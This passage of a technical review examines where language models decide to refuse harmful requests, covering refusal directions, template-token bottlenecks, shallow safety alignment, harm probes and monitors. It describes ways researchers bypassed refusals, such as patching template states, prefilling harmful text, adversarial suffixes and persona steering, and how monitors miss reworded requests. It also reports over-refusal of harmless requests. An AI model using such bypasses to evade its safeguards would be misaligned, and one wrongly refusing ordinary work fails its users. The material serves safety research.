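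The objection weakens the half of the test that uses a harmless request, such as one about a cake. If the refusal direction favours the word "No", a steered model will say "No" whether or not its judgment of the cake has changed. The harmful request is more informative, because a direction that represented harm should have strengthened the "Certainly", whereas steering with the refusal direction replaced it with "No". So the refusal direction is not a harmfulness direction, but it may represent the opening words of a refusal more than a decision not to help.

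The difference affects how researchers count refusals. When *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) disabled more and more safety-related attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) in a Qwen model, the model's replies to one harmful request increasingly opened with an apology and a statement that it did not understand. A search for "I'm sorry" would count this as a recovery of safety, but the paper interprets it as growing uncertainty.

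### How the template collects evidence of harm

Leong and colleagues directly tested whether models rely on the template tokens. They used six chat models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and two versions of Gemma 2. For the analysis, they took harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests that models should refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of ordinary instructions.

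They began with attention. At the last token of the prompt, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. For each head, the researchers added up the weight on the request and on the template, and compared harmful with harmless prompts:

δ(region) = average weight on the region for harmful prompts − average weight on it for harmless prompts

When the request was harmful, some heads shifted their attention strongly towards the template, while attention to the request tended to fall. For one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, attention was on the noun "tea" in a harmless request but shifted to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

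Attention weights show which tokens a head draws from but not whether that information affects the reply, so Leong and colleagues turned to patching. They replaced the value states, the content that attention heads pick up from each token, with those from a harmless prompt. They patched the request and the template separately, starting with the heads that mattered most, and left the last token unchanged. To score the effect quickly, they used a difference-in-means probe on the final hidden state, which distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with 98.7% accuracy on average.

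Patching the template tokens in only a few heads moved the score a long way towards compliance. Patching the request's tokens moved it only a little, and for most models a wide gap remained even after the researchers patched many heads. Changing what the last token draws directly from the request therefore has less effect than changing what it draws from the template.

The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so anything harmful in their states came from the request. The result therefore does not show that the request matters less. When the researchers patched the request's value states, they left the template's value states unchanged, and these already held evidence of harm from the original wording. The experiment identifies the route by which that evidence reaches the reply.

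The patching score is also a proxy for behaviour, so Leong and colleagues checked full replies. They replaced the template's value states in a share of the attention heads while the models answered requests from the public HarmBench test set. Although the requests were unchanged, the models complied about as often as they did under specialised jailbreaks, or more often. The effect was most striking in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks well. Their apparent robustness depended on a few template tokens whose internal states the researchers could alter.

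The same probing method can serve as a defence. Probes trained on the template's middle layers, such as layer 14 in Llama 3 8B, could also tell harmful from harmless text over the first 50 tokens of a reply. Leong and colleagues therefore ran a probe d on each new hidden state x as the model wrote, and pushed the state towards refusal when the score was too high:

if x·d > λ, replace x with x + αd

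Here λ is the threshold for an alarm and α sets the strength of the push. The defence reduced the success of three types of attack:

| Model and attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed jailbreak prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, automatically generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, repeatedly rewritten request | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fixed jailbreak prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
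| Llama 3 8B, automatically generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, repeatedly rewritten request | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These figures measure how often the model complied, but not how many harmless replies the defence would interrupt. They do suggest that the model can refuse after it has started to answer, if something keeps the evidence of harm active. Without the defence, the harm signal peaked early in the reply and stayed high when an attack failed, but declined and stayed low when one succeeded.

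### A timing fault or a bottleneck

The template results suggest a bottleneck, in which the context is available but reaches the reply through a few states that carry only part of it. In a timing fault, the relevant information would arrive too late for those states to affect the outcome. A wider or stronger connection should help with a bottleneck, while a timing fault requires the model to interpret the context sooner or decide later.

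The best evidence for a bottleneck comes from the harmful requests that models accepted in Zhao and colleagues' data. At the end of these requests, the model's internal states resemble those for other harmful requests, yet the model answers. Latent Guard, the researchers' classifier that reads harm directly from that position, can catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. With Qwen 2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal and mostly altered the connection between harm and refusal.

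But a fault in timing could produce much the same pattern. If the model represented a request's harmfulness at its last word only in the upper layers, it might already have settled on complying at the template tokens. The last word's state would still end up in the harmful cluster and the last template token's state in the accepting one. Comparing the two positions layer by layer would help distinguish the explanations. Back-patching the last word's state would be another test, but as with factual questions, it would be uncertain whether this corrects the timing or strengthens a weak signal.

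Leong and colleagues used probes to measure the signal of harm at the last template tokens of Llama 3 8B. When an attack failed, the signal started low, rose sharply in the middle layers and reached the level of an ordinary harmful request. When an attack succeeded, it rose only modestly. This is some evidence that the refusals that survived an attack depended on a signal that a check in the first few layers would have missed. In the successful attacks, the signal may have formed late, or it may never have reached the template tokens.

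Arditi and colleagues saw signs that Qwen 1.8B can fail to use available context. When they appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to prevent refusal, the attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, even though the request was still in the context. The experiment covered only one suffix and one small model.

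Inserting template tokens where they don't normally appear provides further evidence that they have a special role. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) placed the assistant header in the middle of a reply and compared its hidden state with that of the last word the model had written. As the reply grew longer, harmful and harmless replies became easier to distinguish at the header but remained hard to distinguish at the last written word. Leong and colleagues found that their probes also work on ordinary reply tokens, which seems to conflict with this result, but they tested only the first 50 tokens. Later in the reply, the signal may fade from ordinary tokens, while a newly inserted header can still extract it from the preceding text.

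Training may have created this dependence. Safety examples usually put the refusal at the very start of the reply, so gathering evidence of harm is most useful just before that point. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to refuse at any point in a reply. Even in reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, the outcome becomes more predictable towards the end of the prompt.

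*HARC* tried to repair the connection itself. It fine-tuned models so that harmful requests activate the harmfulness direction at the last word and the refusal direction at the template, and so that harmless requests activate neither. For harmful requests, the loss to be minimised is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where each p is the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the corresponding direction, and m is the level it should reach. The average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and over-refusal fell slightly below that of the original models. In Llama, the training targeted layers 25 to 28, and the similarity between the two directions changed little below them. A change so high in the network would be unlikely to work if the model had irrevocably decided by layer 12.

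This is weaker evidence for a bottleneck than it looks. The loss rewards harm and refusal in separate terms, so it doesn't require one to cause the other. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, which could account for some of the improvement.

HARC's measurements also show that a bottleneck at the template can't explain every jailbreak. Some jailbreaks suppressed only the refusal direction and left the harmfulness direction active at the end of the request. Others suppressed both, and signs of harm appeared only in the states of the reply. A better connection between the request and the template would not have stopped this second group, because the request's last state held little evidence of harm to pass on. HARC therefore applied the same training to the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the model's own words had made the harm easier to detect.

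## The view that there is no single moment of decision

Refusal may build up over many layers and over the words of the reply, with no single commitment point. The most direct evidence comes from *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, an August 2026 study of Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. Models of this kind often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Hindi or Tamil. The researchers tried to restore the missing refusals by adding the model's own harm direction to its hidden states.

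They first added it at layer 10 of 19 in a single pass through the network, and used the logit lens to track how much this raised the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of a refusal token.

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

The paper describes the effect as fading within about two layers, although in these figures most of the loss occurs after layer 12. No effect remained at the output. The researchers then added the same vector at layer 10 again for every token the model wrote. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless ones. With a random vector of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests.

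The researchers conclude from this contrast that refusal develops as the model generates text. If the upper layers directly turned the harm signal into a refusal, one push should have affected the output. Since only repeated pushes worked, recognising harm must lead to refusal through the tokens the model writes, which in Sarvam-30B include a reasoning trace.

But the test that added the vector once measured one token's probability, while the test that added it repeatedly scored whole replies. A fairer comparison would add the vector once and score the model's full reply. Before any steering, the model's output probability of opening with the refusal token was roughly 2 in 10^17 (a log-probability of about −38).

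Yet the same researchers placed a commitment point at layers 11 to 12, because steering became less effective between layers 8 and 14. Both findings can be true if each token's pass through the network has its own commitment point but the reply as a whole can still change. The researchers tested the claim about generation only on Sarvam-30B.

Their analysis of the last layer fits the idea of a gradual contest better. In that layer, the expert networks, which replace the MLP in this model, pushed towards refusal with an estimated strength of 9.5, and attention pushed against it with 8.9. Halving the attention step's output restored 54% of the missing refusals with little loss of fluency. In this model, the outcome depends on a small difference between two large effects in the last layer.

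### Harm recognised early, refusal still open later

A long gap between recognising harm and refusing also appears in gpt-oss-20b, a 24-layer open model from OpenAI. In COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026), a probe distinguished harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the refusal did not consolidate until about layer 20. Removing the internal features that detect harm made refusals disappear, while adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength. Recognising harm is therefore necessary but not sufficient for refusal in this model.

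The delay may be shorter than thirteen layers. COAI Research found that steering worked best at layers 12 to 17 and less well after that, so the outcome had become harder to change before layer 20. A single direction at a single layer also gave strong control over refusal, which is surprising if the mechanism is widely spread.

*SafeDepth* tested more directly whether the outcome is still undecided after the model has recognised harm. The researchers used adaptive versions of Llama 3 8B, which save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. At layer 16, a probe on the last input token identified harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful requests still registered as harmful at layer 20 and received a harmful answer.

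The researchers then changed whether the model ran one particular later layer while reading the prompt. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. The other 170 refusals, about 97%, did not change when a layer was skipped. The seven reversals show that recognising harm at layer 16 does not always determine the outcome. However, skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so a reversal doesn't show that the layer normally determines whether the model refuses.

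A larger experiment in the same paper separates reading from writing. Starting from a model that skips layers throughout, the researchers restored the skipped layers in one phase or both:

| Layers restored | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the reply | 36.4% | 4.8% |
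| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

For harmful requests, nearly all the benefit came from computation while reading the prompt, which counts against the stronger claim that refusal forms mainly while the model writes its reply. For harmless requests, computation during writing also mattered. The model wrongly refused 27.6% of them when it used all its layers only for reading, but 7.2% when it used them all for writing too. The first reply token is computed at the last position of the prompt, so it should be the same in both conditions, and the difference must arise after it. Apparently, later computation can correct a reply that was heading for a mistaken refusal.

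### Changing the outcome near the top of the network

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, describe over-refusal in three phases. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a sentence about violence. In the early layers, a probe identified the type of task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. In the middle layers, hidden states clustered by task, most clearly at layer 12. Wrongly refused requests lay in the cluster for their task, close to similar requests that the model answered. This is evidence against an early alarm as the cause of over-refusal, as are the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found.

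Maskey and colleagues say that in the third phase, many attention heads in the late layers jointly commit the model to refusing. To look for a decisive head, they replaced one head's output at the last token with the same head's output on a prompt the model had answered. The most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals, and no head reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests.

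This is weak evidence that the decision is spread over layers. One head supplies only a small part of a hidden state, so replacing it could fail to change the outcome even if a single layer made the whole decision. Steering only layer 30 of 32 cut mistaken refusals from 55% to about 18%, so the outcome could still be changed near the top of the network, and steering one layer was enough to change it in most cases.

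In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026), Zhong and Li changed whether a model refused by intervening at a late layer, without changing the request. They computed a vector for a compliant persona by comparing prompts that told the model to be compliant and prompts that told it the opposite. When they added this vector at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The vector was close to perpendicular to the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel that direction.

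| Intervention alongside the persona vector | Refusal rate in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

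Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate in the late layers, after the model has computed the refusal but before it expresses it. But this location partly reflects their experimental design. They added the persona vector at layer 20, so removing it at layer 18 could not have worked, and removing it at layer 20 immediately undid the intervention. Only 42% of the steered replies were real answers, and 56% were degenerate, many of them incoherent, so the loss of refusals was not simply a switch to compliance.

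Reblitz-Richardson offers some evidence that personas act through the refusal direction itself. He compared how often models complied with borderline requests under different persona instructions. When he removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the differences between personas almost vanished. But compliance had also risen from 75% to 100%, and compliance rates can't differ between personas when the model complies with every request.

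By layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the harmful content of a request no longer overturns a refusal, but the persona result shows that a push at layer 20 still can. So "commitment" at layer 16 means only that the decision no longer depends on the request's original representation, though other changes to the hidden states can still reverse it.

### Concern while reading, refusal while writing

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tracked safety concern and refusal token by token. They gave Gemma 3 27B 20 unsafe medical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless medical questions. A second model translated the hidden state of each token at layer 41 of 62 into a short description. A third model, which never saw the original request, classified each description as neutral, concerned about safety or refusing.

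Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and answered 6. Descriptions of its states while it was reading showed concern for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, all 6 unsafe requests it answered, and none of the harmless ones, so concern did not predict refusal. The descriptions showed explicit refusal during reading for only 5 of the 14 refused requests. Once the reply began, they showed it for all 14 and for none of the 6 that Gemma answered.

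Hauke and colleagues infer that the model commits to refusing during generation, but their method could easily miss an earlier commitment. If the model settled on refusing at the last token of the prompt but above layer 41, the refusal would first show up in the descriptions of the reply. By then the model may already have written "I cannot", so a description of its state would naturally mention refusing. The descriptions may also contain the second model's own guesses. The study covers six answered requests from one model, and its evidence that recognising harm differs from refusing is stronger than its evidence about when refusal begins.

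### Shallow safety alignment

The idea that the first words of a reply are decisive is older than most of these experiments. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. They compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their versions before safety training. For each token of a harmful answer, they measured how much the two versions' predictions of the next token differed, using KL divergence. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

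This training works in ordinary use because of how the probability of a reply breaks down. For a request x and a harmful answer h made of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The model then almost never begins the harmful answer, but it would still finish it if something made it begin.

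The first few words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version normally refused almost every such request, but it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when its reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer.

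If alignment is shallow, deciding too early would mean settling on a response in the first few tokens of the reply and not reconsidering it. Every token of the reply can draw on the whole prompt, so a model that reconsidered at each one would have many chances to use a caveat it had initially neglected. Ordinary safety training does little to teach this. People who write training examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and if a model always opens with a refusal, training never penalises what it would have done after a different opening.

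Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 on 256 requests paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came at once in half the training cases and followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the rest, so the model had to learn to recover. After this training, when its response was started with forty tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. With five tokens, the rate was 2.8%. The success rate of attacks using an automatically generated suffix fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The model remained almost as useful on ordinary instructions.

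They also proposed penalising changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, to keep later fine-tuning from undoing safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9% without the penalty and to 4.6% with it. This supports their account, since protecting only those few tokens preserved most of the refusals.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates on the opening. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, even an untrained model tends to continue it as one, so the later tokens leave little to learn. They prove that if the untrained model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction there (the signal from which training adjusts the model) is smaller than

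C √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in its parameters. At ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2C. The probabilities they measured were nearer 0.5, however, and at ε = 0.5 the limit is C, which implies no reduction at all. The measurements support the general tendency but do not meet the theorem's conditions.

Lyu and colleagues also found that learning to recover at the start of a reply doesn't fully carry over to later positions. They placed 25 tokens of harmful text either at the start of Llama 2's reply or partway through a refusal, and measured how often the model continued with harmful content:

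| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recovery from the start, as proposed by Qi and colleagues | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recovery from positions throughout the reply | 6.5% | 2.7% |

A model can therefore be made to comply even after it has written a long stretch of refusal, which is hard to explain if the refusal was fixed at the end of the prompt. But the researchers supplied the harmful text, which the model would almost never write after a refusal in normal use. The experiment thus shows how fragile the refusal is under interference, rather than how the model ordinarily reaches it.

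Other remedies create new points at which the model can judge a request. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts the assistant header partway through a reply, and even a single token of that header works far better than a generic token such as a line break. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the intervention near the start but replaces the refusal opening with a written assessment that ends in an explicit decision. The changes from training then spread over the assessment, peak around the decision token and fade afterwards. Developers who train a model this way give it an identifiable moment of decision.

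### Several copies or no decision

A refusal that survives the removal of any one layer, head or token doesn't show that the model never makes a decision in one place, because the model could have decided once and stored the result in several places. Suppose a model refuses whenever the evidence of harm across ten hidden states adds up to more than 1. If each state contributes 0.15, the total is 1.5, and the model still refuses after researchers remove one state. It also still refuses if each state holds a copy of an earlier decision worth 2. Removing nine states distinguishes the two cases, because a single remaining copy worth 2 is enough to produce a refusal and a single contribution of 0.15 is not.

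None of these studies ran that test, but *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) came close with Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers. The researchers took seven requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another, and patched hidden states from the answered version into the refused one. Replacing the state at the last prompt position removed the refusal in four of the seven cases at layers 51 to 54. Replacing the states of all 22 tokens from the request's final punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed it in all seven, and again in seven new cases at layer 52.

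In three of the original cases, the other closing tokens were enough to produce a refusal without the last one. Refusal was spread over tokens, but the states at one layer still determined the outcome before the model began its reply. While writing, the model could also draw on the unaltered states below the patched layer, but these did not restore the refusal. For these requests, several full or partial copies of a decision explain the results better than a decision that forms during the reply.

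A gradual build-up across layers is similarly ambiguous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used a trained version of the logit lens on open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, and found that the probability of refusal rose gradually through the layers in all three fields. The upper layers might be computing whether to refuse or converting an earlier decision into words.

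The finding that a few components can control refusal also does not settle whether there is a single moment of decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and other work that bypassed safety training through a single neuron. This is evidence against a mechanism spread evenly over the network. But the same neuron operates at every token, so a small mechanism could still act repeatedly throughout a reply.

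The best argument against a single moment of decision is that a model's state at the end of the prompt only gives a probability for each possible first token, and software then draws one at random. Qi and colleagues obtained harmful answers from Llama 2 to 54.9% of the requests in one test set by sampling its replies under varied settings, without changing the prompt. The hidden states at the end of the prompt were the same whichever reply came out, so for those requests they had set the odds of a refusal but not the outcome. When nearly all the probability is on refusing, the model has in effect decided by the end of the prompt, but when the probability is divided, it commits only as it writes its first few words.

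## Whether a readable signal shows that a decision has been made

All three views depend partly on probes. A probe that predicts a refusal may be detecting the model's decision, but it may instead be detecting the words of the request, or features that would make almost any model refuse it.

### Probes that detect wording

Researchers usually train harm probes on dangerous requests and ordinary instructions, which differ in vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harm, so a probe can score highly by detecting any one of these differences. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models and found accuracy above 98% when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. On harmful requests from two other datasets, the probes detected between 0% and 43%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well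 as the probes on the original datasets, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests because they had learned how dangerous requests are typically phrased. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the requests as harmless.

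A probe can perform well even on a network that has learned nothing. In an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace tested harm directions at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B and found an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start, when its weights were still close to random. Different words produce different vectors even in a random network, and this difference was enough to produce the high score. When they reworded the test requests with different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

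Readings from shallow layers are especially prone to this problem. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish ten categories of harm at the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B. Its average AUROC was 0.903 after the first of 28 layers and only 0.937 at the best layer. A single layer can do little more than collect words from the prompt, so the 91% accuracy that COAI Research found by layer 7 of gpt-oss-20b would be weak evidence of early recognition by itself. Their stronger evidence is that refusals disappeared when they removed the features that detect harm.

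### Why harm and refusal rise and fall together

A probe that responds to more than wording may still fail to distinguish harm from refusal, because the requests that models refuse in ordinary data are mostly harmful. Karne (2026) shows in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on its wording. He wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, with the same intent at each level. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only in a softer wording, 86% drew at least one answer that was harmful when judged against the original request, so the indirect versions were not simply milder requests.

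The internal harm signal fell along with the refusals. Karne measured it at the end-of-instruction position, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless requests. Refused requests scored +3.1 to +4.9, depending on the wording, while answered ones scored +1.2 to +1.5. Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built on this signal, flagged 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those it answered.

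Blunt wording thus raises both the harm signal and the chance of refusal, so a probe trained on one will predict the other. The result also qualifies the finding that harmful requests still look harmful inside the model when it accepts them. In Karne's data, these requests look more harmful than ordinary ones but much less harmful than those the model refuses. Some failures may therefore occur because the model underestimates the harm, not because it decides too early.

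### Separating the model's judgment from its plan

Mishra and colleagues treat the score that a detector gives to a prompt x as a mixture of two signals:

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + noise

J, the judgment, is what the content of the request suggests about harm. P, the plan, rises with the model's probability of refusing x. If the plan dominates, the detector may still catch many harmful requests, but a jailbreak that makes the model less likely to refuse will also lower the score. The weights a and b can't be worked out from the scores because the judgment and the plan both derive from the same request.

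Mishra and colleagues therefore compared models that disagree. They took the prompts that one of two models, A and B, refused and the other answered. On these prompts, π_AB is the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals, and π_BA is the same figure for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

An invented example with four prompts shows how it works:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Score shared by both models | Separate score for B |
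|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Answers | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Refuses | Answers | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Answers | Refuses | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Answers | Refuses | 0.2 | 0.4 |

There are four ways to pair a prompt that A refused with one that A answered. The shared score is higher for the refused prompt in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. Model B did the opposite of A on every prompt, so the same scores give π_BA = 0.25, and Π is 0. Π would be 0 whatever the shared scores were, because every pair that counts for one model counts against the other.

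Now suppose B has the separate score in the last column while A keeps its old one. In three of the four pairs, B's score is higher for the prompt that B refused, so π_BA is 0.75 and Π rises to 0.5. A positive Π means that the scores contain information specific to each model's own behaviour.

For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated Π for each model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal word, the closest they could get to a pure plan, and got 0.45 to 0.49. Π was below 1 because they labelled refusals from the full reply, and the first token doesn't always match that label. The test can miss a plan that all the models share, because it would cancel out just as a shared judgment does.

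### What the two read positions contain

The study covered 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It used 38 readers (methods of scoring a hidden state), made up of 19 combinations of classifier and training data, each applied at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. The researchers measured detection on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded to look like the opposite class. For example, some harmful requests were wrapped in a persuasive argument, and some harmless ones contained violent words. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each reader's threshold so that the reader flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

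These are the medians for Latent Guard, trained as Zhao and colleagues proposed. The first two rows come from a separate set of 1,048 prompts on which the models often disagreed:

| Measure | End-of-instruction position | End-of-prompt position |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement statistic Π | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| How many times higher the odds of refusal become when the score rises by one standard deviation, comparing prompts alike in harm and in how many other models refuse them | 1.15 | 4.9 |
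| AUROC for harm on reworded prompts | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Harmful reworded prompts caught | 23% | 44% |

At the end of the request, the signal is largely independent of whether this model will refuse. This supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported, and it rests on better labels. Zhao and colleagues had partly relied on runs that left out the template tokens after the request, and they counted replies without a refusal as acceptances. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3 8B, the number of "accepted" harmful requests rose from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Most of the new replies were incoherent.

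The signal was independent of the refusal, but it wasn't a good detector of harm. A TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, reached an AUROC of 0.75 and ranked prompts by harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models. The TF-IDF classifier had more training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65. An ordinary linear probe did better, at 0.81, but classifiers trained on sentence embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes from the text) did about as well. Jev, a commercial classifier from the company TypeSafe, caught 67% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate, so the prompts were not hopelessly ambiguous.

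At the end of the prompt, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. The median gain within a model was 7 points, since the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. The gain follows the refusal decision, so it doesn't show that the model knew about harm it failed to act on. Every reader with a Π of at least 0.25 caught more than the refusal did, while no reader with a Π of 0.18 or less reliably did so. No reader had a Π between those values. More training on harm labels also made the linear probe worse at this position. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8 points more than the refusal did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points less, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the probe's advantage had come from judging harm, more harm labels should have helped.

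Part of the gain also comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for phrases from a fixed list, which misses refusals worded differently. An outside language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, and found harmful help in only 13. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or unrecognised refusals. But some of the replies that Latent Guard flagged complied fully, so better counting of refusals doesn't explain the whole gain.

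The layer-by-layer measurements are the most useful for the question of timing. At the end-of-prompt position, Π was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the layers and reached 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%. On the reworded prompts, it began to rise 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. This fits the view that a model's own decision forms at the template tokens in the middle layers, after it has read the whole request.

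The evidence is less clear for over-refusal. In 6 of the 15 models, including Llama 3 8B, Latent Guard's score at the end of the instruction still helped predict which harmless requests the model would refuse, even among requests that other models refused equally often. In those models, a mistaken refusal may begin to form before the model processes the template. Mishra and colleagues also tested only fairly simple classifiers at two positions, so they could have missed a plan spread over several tokens.

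### When the refusal words appear

The logit lens seems to show the decision more directly, because it tracks when refusal words become the model's top prediction. Howard and colleagues applied it to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I".

| Block (of 28) | Replies in which "sorry" was the top prediction |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 |
| 23 | 17 of 17 |

Howard and colleagues warn that the lens result at block 22 "does not identify a causal refusal decision point". The lens used the state that predicts "sorry", which comes after the model has already written "I'm". By then, a probe could have predicted the refusal from the last token of the prompt. Such probes reached an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across the seven models tested.

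The probe's near-perfect score doesn't show when the model made its decision either. Howard and colleagues' prompts include both harmful and harmless requests, so a probe can do well partly by recognising harm. Mishra and colleagues compared harmful prompts alone, and Latent Guard, applied at the end of the prompt, predicted refusals with a median AUROC of 0.90. This fell to 0.76 when they compared only prompts that the same share of the other models had refused. The two studies use different models and probes, but these lower figures better indicate how much a reading reveals about one model's own decision.

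### Text-only baselines and matched pairs

Researchers can test whether a probe detects more than wording by comparing it with a classifier that uses only the text. The comparison is most informative when wording doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful, as in XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on kinds of XSTest prompt that were excluded from their training data. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so hidden states can contain more information about harm than word or letter counts do.

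These probes came from base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The probe from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well on the assistant version, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.91. Much of what a harm probe detects is therefore present before a developer trains the model to refuse.

The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier shrank on OR-Bench, another set of prompts for testing over-refusal, where the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos did not test whether any model used the information that the probes found.

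Matched pairs are a harder test, because the harmful and harmless requests in each pair concern the same topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 450 such pairs, which contrast, for example, deploying malicious software with analysing it for an authorised investigation. Probes trained on broad data had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar broad data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. Word-count classifiers with the same training data scored 0.54 to 0.57, close to guessing. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. They still ranked the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so they had detected more than the topic.

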